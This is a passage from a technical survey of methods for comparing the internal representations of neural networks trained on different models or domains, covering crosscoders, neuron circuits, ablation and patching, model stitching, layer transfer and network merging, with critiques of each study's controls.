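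Independently trained models have unrelated coordinates, so a shared feature has no reason to point the same way in both. This explains the unrelated directions more simply than Chaudhari and colleagues' interpretation that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. Unrelated directions are informative when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, but here we'd expect them whether or not the models share the feature.

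They then added features that were forced to be shared by giving them the same decoder vector for both models. The penalty ratio that had worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. Their best crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance in the activations. They sorted its features by a slightly different norm ratio, also from 0 to 1, and counted 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model (below 0.3), 3,226 specific to the dense model (above 0.7) and 18,940 shared ones.

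But the ratios did not form three separate groups, so these counts depend on the chosen cut-offs. Forcing a feature to have one direction in two unrelated coordinate systems could also distort the counts. The study doesn't include a crosscoder for two dense models with different random starts, which would show how many exclusive features to expect from models with the same design.

### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

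Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, one set of features, S, serves both models, while the sets E_A and E_B each serve only one. Training minimises

‖h_A − Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖h_B − Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + α L_aux

The first sum runs over the features in E_A and S, and the second over those in E_B and S. L_aux is an auxiliary term with weight α, and BatchTopK keeps the features sparse. A feature in E_A cannot read from or contribute to model B, so making it shared has no advantage.

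They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of these exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it usually also gave more false positives. That may be acceptable when searching for dangerous behaviour, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one, but it is a serious drawback when estimating how much two networks share.

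The second test compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature. They then amplified the original feature in its own model and the translation in the other. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting answers from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. Features from the dedicated sets received the top score more often than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder. The standard crosscoder's features were never completely exclusive, since the shorter decoder vector was typically more than a tenth as long as the other.

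One Qwen feature promoted the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random start or the size of the exclusive sets. One Llama feature promoted the idea that America is superior to other countries and appeared in four of the runs. Most features in the exclusive sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

Exclusivity is partly a product of the design. Each exclusive set has a fixed size, 5 percent of the dictionary in the main experiments, and training will tend to fill it whether or not the models differ. Two identical networks would probably end up with two sets of near-duplicates. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw something similar in preliminary experiments comparing base models with fine-tuned versions, where one model's exclusive features mirrored the other's. The size of the exclusive sets therefore doesn't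 measure how much two networks have in common. An exclusive feature may also represent a concept that the other model has too, but in a form that no linear map can translate.

### The case for staying with neurons

All these methods analyse the networks through a second trained model. Neurons need no extra training, and they describe the network's computation exactly. A dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained, and the unexplained part can matter. In Minder and colleagues' comparison of Gemma models, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour over full responses as the reconstruction did. A dictionary trained on one network may also fit an altered copy less well, as happened in Friedman and Song's fact-editing experiments.

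*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual argument for dictionaries, which is that circuits made of neurons are too large to understand. Earlier comparisons used an MLP's outputs to the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary, instead of its neurons' activations.

For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. About 200 neurons, chosen by their relevance patching scores, reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the other MLP neurons were held at their average values. Circuits made of dictionary features were no sparser or more accurate than the neuron circuits.

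*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tests how far this extends beyond a single grammatical task by searching the same model for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers with 86,016 neurons in total, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Keeping only these six and four others that rank among the most important in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts barely changed most predictions after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions a great deal, but removing any one of the six did almost nothing because their effects are largely redundant.

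Groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, and for the contribution of at least twelve layers on 3.3 percent. The search may have missed some groups, but many of the remaining predictions probably depend on features spread over many neurons.

Both studies examine one network at a time. A circuit of 200 neurons may describe each of two networks well, but the two circuits may still be hard to match because each network can mix its features differently. Matching is easier for a fine-tuned network, since most neurons keep their indices and the analyst can compare their importance directly. Neurons are therefore the better starting point for a fine-tuned network, and a BatchTopK crosscoder can then help show what a changed neuron now responds to.

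For independently trained networks, neither neuron matching nor learned dictionaries and crosscoders are reliable alone. Neuron matching misses features that the networks combine differently in their neurons, while dictionaries and crosscoders can miss real differences or show false ones, depending on their size, sparsity rule and random start. A feature is a stronger candidate for being domain-specific if it appears in crosscoders trained from several random starts and passes Minder and colleagues' scaling test. The analyst should also train a crosscoder with the same settings on two networks from the same domain and count the features it assigns to only one of them.

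## Testing by intervention what networks from different domains share

Two neurons can be active on the same inputs without later layers using them in the same way. Suppose the source and target networks each have a wheel detector with an activation of 4 on a picture of a bicycle, and each network gives the picture a bicycle score of 25. In the source network, the link from the detector to that score has a weight of 5, so the detector contributes 20. In the target network the weight is 0.1, so the detector contributes only 0.4 and almost all of the score comes from elsewhere in the network.

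Neither activation matching nor a crosscoder can detect this difference, because both use only activations. Importance scores help, but most only estimate the effect of changing a part, whereas an intervention changes the part and measures the effect.

### Removing matched neurons from both networks

The most direct test is to remove the matched neurons from each network, usually by setting them to their average activations, and run both networks on the same pictures. Suppose this lowers accuracy in both networks by 30 percentage points on bicycles but only 2 on calculators. If removing random sets of the same size from the same layers has little effect, both networks evidently need the matched neurons to recognize bicycles. If accuracy on calculators instead fell as much as on bicycles, the neurons might matter to almost everything, like the Qwen3-4B neurons whose removal harmed performance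 on both Python and general knowledge.

Removing neurons with different roles can reduce accuracy equally. For example, removing a wheel detector from one network and a handlebar detector from the other could lower accuracy on bicycles by the same amount. Comparing which pictures each network then gets wrong would help to distinguish the two detectors, because removing the wheel detector should do the most damage on pictures where the wheels are visible. If removing a neuron does no damage, the network may still normally use it, since other neurons may do the same job.

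The opposite test is to keep the chosen parts and remove everything else. Prakash and colleagues did this with the 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. They set all other heads to their average outputs, left the MLPs intact, and repeated the test in three fine-tuned models.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Complete model | The 72 heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
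| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% |

With only the inherited heads, the two arithmetic models still did better than the full base model. However, the random control is very easy to beat. Each prompt names seven objects, so guessing among them would be right 14 percent of the time. Random heads score about zero, which means removing so many heads stops the model from even naming one of the objects. A harder control would replace only some of the 72 heads with random ones.

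### Copying activations from one model into another

Copying activations between prompts can reveal what information a head carries. In one of Prakash and colleagues' prompts, Box X contains a document, Box Y a pot and Box Z a cross, and the question is what Box X contains. In another, three other boxes contain a book, a cup and a computer, and the question is about the third. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from the model's run on the second prompt into its run on the first. The model should then answer "computer" if the heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if they carry the object's place in the list.

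Some heads carried the position of the right object and others the object itself. A first group appears to read the structure of the list, a second detects the position of the right object, a third passes the position on, and a fourth uses it to fetch the object. The groups whose function the test could identify had the same function in all four models, which is much better evidence of a shared role than an overlap of head indices. The fourth group fetched the object better after fine-tuning.

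Cross-model activation patching copies activations between models instead of between prompts:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt.
2. Replace the outputs of one group of heads in the base model with the outputs of the same heads in the fine-tuned model.
3. Let the base model finish its computation, and see whether it answers correctly more often.

Copying the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into the base model raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model they came from. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped. The base model's later layers can therefore use what the fine-tuned heads produce.

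The result doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the fetching heads. Their outputs already encode the answer, so copying them also transfers any benefit from the fine-tuned model's earlier layers. Copying the heads' weights would separate improvements in the heads from improvements in earlier layers. When Gupta and colleagues copied query and output weights in their study of hinted answers, the model's behaviour barely changed. The groups of heads that Prakash and colleagues copied also came from the arithmetic models' larger circuits of 175 heads, so part of the gain may come from heads that the base model's circuit lacks. Copying from Vicuna would be a useful control because it tracks boxes hardly better than the base model, so the benefit should be small.

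Copying activations directly works here because fine-tuning left the models' coordinates compatible. If two networks were trained independently, entry 5 of a head's output means something different in each, so the activations must first be translated into the other network's coordinates.

### Stitching the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching learns this translation. It joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small trained layer T:

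h(x) = back_B(T(front_A(x)))

Training changes only T and leaves the two halves frozen. T usually multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds constants. In a convolutional network it applies the same matrix at every position, so joining two layers of 256 channels takes 256² + 256 = 65,792 trained parameters. If the joined network is about as accurate as B, researchers call A and B compatible at that layer. Reordering or rotating A's neurons doesn't affect this result, since T can undo it.

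Early studies joined independently trained networks in this way with very little loss and concluded that successful networks learn functionally similar representations. Later work has made this conclusion doubtful.

#### When the stitching layer does the work

Suppose a set of images contains only 0s on red backgrounds and 1s on green backgrounds. Network A detects only colour, while the later layers of network B take input from one neuron for loops and another for straight strokes. If the connecting map T sends "red" to the loop neuron and "green" to the stroke neuron, the joined network classifies every image correctly without using the digits' shapes.

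Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that real networks behave this way. They even removed the digits, leaving plain coloured images, and joined a colour classifier to the back of a network trained on greyscale digits. The joined network classified the coloured images with 100 percent accuracy at every layer where they tried the join. The digit network alone reached 99 percent accuracy on digits.

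Smith and colleagues also replaced the front network with clusters of random numbers, one cluster per class, which they fed through T into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5 percent when the noise entered before the first or second block of layers, 97 percent before the third, and 100 percent at every later point. The same network classified only 76 percent of real photographs correctly. They also joined an ImageNet network to the last layer of a birdsong classifier. The combined network sorted ten classes of photographs with 88 percent accuracy, compared with the birdsong classifier's 78 percent on birdsong.

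The clearest sign that T itself can make stitching succeed came from cutting a digit classifier in two and stitching it back together with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to count as an 8. Neither half had learned the new labels, yet stitching succeeded, especially in later layers. Smith and colleagues suggest that any front half works if it gathers the inputs of each class into a separate cluster, whatever cues it uses. Accuracy fell when they spread out the noise clusters until the clusters overlapped.

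A failed stitch also proves little, because training may have missed a suitable T, and a front that performs poorly on its own task will give poor results through any T.

#### Better ways to train and test the stitch

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether stitching meets a basic requirement. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of its network, and more similar to its counterpart in a retrained network than to that network's other layers. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the correct layer scored as most similar under each measure.

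| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch trained to match activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Centred kernel alignment | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When T was trained on labels, a different layer often scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. Balogh and Jelasity argue that T creates activations that lead to the right answer but that B never produces on real images. Direct matching, the second row, instead trains T to reproduce B's own activations on the same images. It doesn't use labels, so T can't learn the task. But it also counts every difference between the activations, including those that B's later layers ignore.

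Another control is to stitch from a network with random weights, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes as a measure of unwanted learning by T. If a trained front gives 85 percent accuracy and a random front gives 60, training the front accounts for only 25 points. But this control would not detect the problem with the colour classifier, because its training did produce well-separated classes.

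Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tackle that case by looking at what A ignores. For each photograph x, they start from random noise and adjust it into an image x′ that A's front represents almost identically:

‖front_A(x′) − front_A(x)‖ / ‖front_A(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. They train T on these images, with B's own responses to them as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary photographs. If A detects only colour, x′ can have the right colour and no digit. B then responds to x′ quite differently than to x, so T learns a translation that fails on real images. If A and B rely on the same cues, T learns the right translation.

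This reduced the false compatibility between networks that use different cues. It also made networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) look less similar to ordinary networks than they had in earlier stitching studies. However, images grown from noise can be very unnatural, so B may respond to them oddly even if it uses the same cues as A.

### Copying whole layers to a new task

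A much older test copies layers and retrains everything after them. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those on B. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of network B. The loss caused by the change of task is then

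accuracy with B's layers − accuracy with A's layers

The control matters because copying layers can lower accuracy even when the task stays the same. When B's own layers 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 were frozen and the layers above them were retrained on B, the network did not regain its original accuracy. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other during the first training, and the new upper layers could not learn to fit the frozen ones as well. Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss came from separating layers that had adapted to each other. At layers 6 and 7, the control nearly regained its original accuracy, so most of the remaining loss came from features specific to A.

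Yosinski and colleagues then made the halves as different as they could, putting 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 classes of natural things in the other. When they froze the first seven transferred layers, accuracy was 25 percentage points below that of a network trained directly on the target half, compared with 8 points for randomly split halves. Transferred layers still did better than random filters. With three or more random layers, accuracy was near chance, though at least one such network failed to train.

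When the copied layers were trained further, networks transferred between the random halves were 1.6 points better on average than networks trained only on B. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the control copies trained just as long without showing it. Some effect of training on A therefore lasted through 450,000 further training steps, though the experiment doesn't show which weights were responsible.

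Good transfer shows that layers are useful for the second domain, but a network trained on that domain might not have learned the same ones. The retrained upper layers are also far more powerful than a stitching layer, so they can use features that B's own upper layers could not.

In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), Magill, Qureshi and de Haan compared this test with a measure of similarity. They trained small networks to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square. They varied the task by moving the charge, and trained networks from four random starts for each position. Their measure, based on canonical correlation, is roughly the number of directions of activity that two layers share.

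In networks with 20 neurons per layer, training on the same task from different random starts changed about 15 percent of the directions in the third and fourth layers, so only differences beyond that could come from the task. The first layers stayed general as the charge moved, while deeper layers became more specific. The layer-copying test showed the same trends but took far more computation. The pattern Yosinski and colleagues found therefore isn't limited to photographs, but the depth at which layers become specific depends on the network and the tasks.

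### Graphs that need no neuron matching

Transfer experiments take a lot of compute, so Song, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DEPARA*, tried to predict the experiments' results. They describe each network by a graph whose nodes are the probe images instead of the neurons. Both networks' graphs then have the same nodes, so they can be compared without matching neurons between the networks.

Each node carries a map of the pixels that most affect the chosen layer. If F(x) is the layer's list of activations, the score of pixel xᵢ is

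xᵢ · ∂‖F(x)‖²/∂xᵢ

Each edge holds the cosine similarity between the layer's activations on two images. To compare two graphs, Song and colleagues average the cosine similarity of the maps, then add λ times the rank correlation of the edges. If two networks both represent a bicycle as closer to a motorcycle than to a calculator, the bicycle–motorcycle edge is higher than the bicycle–calculator edge in both graphs, whichever neurons the networks use. A predecessor, *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (2019), used only the maps.

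The first test used networks trained on indoor vision tasks such as estimating depth. An earlier project, Taskonomy, had measured how well each network transfers to the other tasks by training each transfer. For 15 of 17 target tasks, the network that DEPARA ranked first was among the five best sources. Computing the graphs took about 20 GPU hours, compared with thousands for Taskonomy.

The second test changed the domain but kept the labels. One network learned to recognize 12 kinds of object in synthetic images, and the target data were real photographs of the same 12 kinds. Song and colleagues froze the first layers of either this network or one trained on ImageNet, then trained the remaining layers on 10 or 1 percent of the target data. The table gives accuracy on the target photographs.

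| Frozen layers | Synthetic, 10% | Synthetic, 1% | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 62.7% | 37.2% | 69.2% | 40.2% |
| First 13 | 54.2% | 40.4% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| First 18 | 36.1% | 29.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| None, trained only on target data | 61.7% | 32.3% | 61.7% | 32.3% |

Having the same 12 labels evidently helped less than having learned from real photographs, though ImageNet is also larger and more varied. The best number of layers to freeze depended on the amount of target data as well as on the domains. Freezing the synthetic network's late layers hurt performance when target data was plentiful, but when it was scarce, freezing the first 13 layers worked best, even though they fitted the photographs imperfectly.

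DEPARA's similarity score tracked these accuracies closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But Song and colleagues set λ to 1 for the larger sample and 10 for the smaller. For the synthetic network with 1 percent of the data, setting λ to 10 selects layer 13, the best layer tested, while setting it to 1 would select layer 3, which reached only 35.5 percent accuracy. The method also can't identify shared neurons, because it only compares which pixels matter and how each network groups the images.

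### Separating shared data from shared tasks

Most comparisons between domains change the inputs and the labels together. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the two separately and compared whole layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA).

They first trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on the same classes and varied the fraction of training images the two shared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted CKA rose only modestly, from 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with all images shared.

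Next, they varied the proportion of classes, and therefore of images, that the two networks shared. As this overlap grew, similarity usually rose, but on CIFAR-100's own test images it fell from about 0.76 to 0.65. For the same networks, similarity rose on images of digits from other collections. The effect of sharing classes can therefore reverse depending on which images are used to compare the networks. The paper attributes the fall to a wider spread of activations, but this explanation is doubtful, because CKA doesn't change when all activations grow by the same factor.

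Li, Vu and colleagues made 800,000 images that each combine a colour, a shape and a digit. They trained both networks on the same images with different labels, so that only the task differed.

| Labels for the two networks | Classes per network | Fitted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shape for one, digit for the other | 8 and 10 | 0.01 |
| Two attributes each, one in common | 80 or 100 | 0.33 |
| All three attributes for both | 800 | 0.65 |

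Networks trained on identical images had almost nothing in common by this measure when one learned shapes and the other digits. This is strong evidence that what a network has to predict can matter more than what its images contain. However, the number of classes rises along with the overlap. A network with 800 classes has to keep far more information about each image, and that alone could make two networks more alike. Comparing two networks that both learn only shapes, from different random starts, would show how much of the increase comes from sharing a task.

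Li, Vu and colleagues also measured the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. These values measure how predictably similarity changes, not how much, and they come from different datasets and mixes of models, so they don't establish that tasks generally matter more than data.

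Shared labels help when comparing networks trained on Amazon and webcam pictures. If one network learned to name objects and the other to name their colours, a low overlap of important neurons could be due to the different tasks rather than the different kinds of picture.

### Merging networks trained on separate tasks

Merging tests whether matched neurons are interchangeable. If a neuron in network A and its match in network B do the same job, an analyst should be able to replace both with their average. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023) tried this in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, using networks trained from different random initializations on disjoint sets of classes.

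The table gives accuracy when the merged network chooses among the classes of both tasks. "Both networks, unmerged" is the accuracy from running the two original networks side by side, which is the practical upper limit.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 + 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 + 50 | ImageNet, 200 + 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A alone | 48.2% | 41.6% | 37.2% |
| Weights averaged by index | 43.0% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
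| Neurons reordered, then averaged | 58.4% | 42.8% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt, all layers | 79.1% | 54.9% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt, early layers only | 83.8% | 70.2% | 60.9% |
| Both networks, unmerged | 87.4% | 73.5% | 63.3% |

Averaging the two networks after reordering one's neurons to match the other's worked better than averaging them by index. But on CIFAR-100 the merged network barely outperformed network A alone, which had never trained on half of the classes, and on ImageNet it performed far worse than either original network.

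#### Merging neurons within each network

One-to-one matching fails because it pairs every neuron with one from the other network, even if the other network has nothing similar. Suppose network A has two nearly identical wheel detectors and network B has two nearly identical beak detectors. One-to-one matching must pair each wheel detector with a beak detector, so each merged neuron responds equally to wheels and beaks, at half the original strength. ZipIt can instead merge the two wheel detectors with each other and the two beak detectors with each other, which leaves one neuron that detects wheels and one that detects beaks, both at full strength.

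To do this, ZipIt puts the n neurons of A's layer and the n of B's layer in one list, repeatedly merges the most correlated remaining pair, and stops at n merged neurons. If f_A and f_B are the two layers' activations, the merged activations are

f* = M(f_A ‖ f_B)

where ‖ joins the two lists and each row of M averages one pair. Before the next layer, a second matrix U copies each average back to the two places it came from. The merged weights are

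W* = M_A W_A U_A + M_B W_B U_B

where M_A and M_B are the parts of M that act on each network's neurons, and U_A and U_B are the parts of the previous layer's U that restore each network's inputs.

Merging neurons within a network loses little only if some of them are redundant. Stoica and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-100 when they allowed more than 80 percent of the merges to be within one network. Allowing such merges made no difference on ImageNet, probably because the networks had few redundant neurons. It didn't help narrow networks on CIFAR-100 either. How much two networks seem to share therefore depends on their width as well as their domains.

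#### Stopping at an intermediate layer

ZipIt can also merge only the early layers and leave the rest of each network unchanged. Merging 13 of 20 layers brought the CIFAR networks close to the upper limit. On ImageNet, merging 22 of 50 layers gave 55.8 percent, and merging only 10 gave the 60.9 percent in the table.

This fits the finding that early layers are more general, but it doesn't test that finding cleanly, because merging fewer layers also leaves more neurons for the two tasks. With only 10 of the 50 layers merged, the ImageNet network takes 90 percent as much computation as the two originals, so it would be surprising if it did much worse. Merging can also fail between networks that learned the same classes. To attribute the loss to the tasks, an analyst would have to merge pairs trained on the same 200 classes and compare the loss at each depth.

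The CIFAR networks may also be more alike than most because Stoica and colleagues trained both to predict CLIP's representations of the class names, which gave them a common output space. When they merged pairs of ResNet-50s trained on separate datasets of dogs, pets and birds, joining all but the last layer gave an average accuracy of 37.1 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for only reordering the neurons and 75.5 percent for the unmerged networks.

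### Keeping some weights and resetting the rest

Another way to find out what a network carries from one task to the next is to keep some of its trained weights, reset the others, and see how fast it learns the second task. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) did this with tasks that share no obvious knowledge. A small convolutional network first memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 images, then memorised a new set of random labels. After about five epochs on the first task, each further epoch saved about one epoch on the second. Even training first on images of random pixels helped.

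To locate the benefit, Yu and Guth kept one type of weight from the first task and reset all others to their starting values. Keeping only the convolutional weights preserved much of the benefit, and so did keeping only the fully connected weights of the last layer. Both types may therefore have stored something useful.

But the norm of the last layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) had grown to 23.7 times its starting value, while that of the convolutional weights had grown to 1.14 times. Yu and Guth therefore multiplied each layer's weights by a single number that restored the starting norm and left the pattern of the weights unchanged. The benefit from the fully connected weights then vanished, while the benefit from the convolutional weights stayed almost the same.

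Large last-layer weights can speed up learning without storing anything about the task. If the last layer computes Wy from the activations y, the earlier layers receive the training signal Wᵀe, where e is the error signal at the output. Multiplying W by 23.7 multiplies this signal by 23.7 for the same e, so the earlier layers can take larger steps.

The convolutional benefit was a matter of pattern, but not entirely of individual neurons. Writing a layer's weights as W = USVᵀ, with one row of W per neuron, Yu and Guth replaced U with the corresponding matrix from the untrained network. This keeps the covariance

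C = (1/n)WᵀW

which describes how strongly the layer as a whole reads each combination of its inputs, but it changes which neuron reads what. Part of the benefit survived once they had realigned the layers with one another. When they kept U and reset the covariance, the benefit disappeared. The network therefore learned faster partly because of a property of each whole layer, which a list of matched neurons could easily miss or wrongly credit to particular neurons.

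These results come from one small network and measure how fast it memorises, not how well it classifies new images. They still give a good reason to add controls to any claim that a weight carries shared knowledge. Suppose an analyst finds a set of links that matter for both Amazon and webcam pictures, copies them from the Amazon network into a fresh one, and sees that it learns the webcam pictures faster. The same experiment can be run with altered copies:

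| Copied weights | What a surviving benefit would mean |
|---|---|
| The links, rescaled to their starting size | Growth in size doesn't explain the benefit |
| The links, with their values shuffled within each layer | The particular pattern of links isn't needed |
| As many random trained links from the same layers | The benefit isn't specific to the chosen links |
| The layer's covariance, with the neurons changed | The benefit doesn't depend on those particular neurons |

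If the benefit survives rescaling but disappears under each of the other changes, the links probably carry something that both domains use. The analyst should then remove them from the finished webcam network, because weights can speed up early training without being needed at the end. If removing the links hurts performance, the analyst can reasonably treat them as shared knowledge rather than as large weights that only made training faster.
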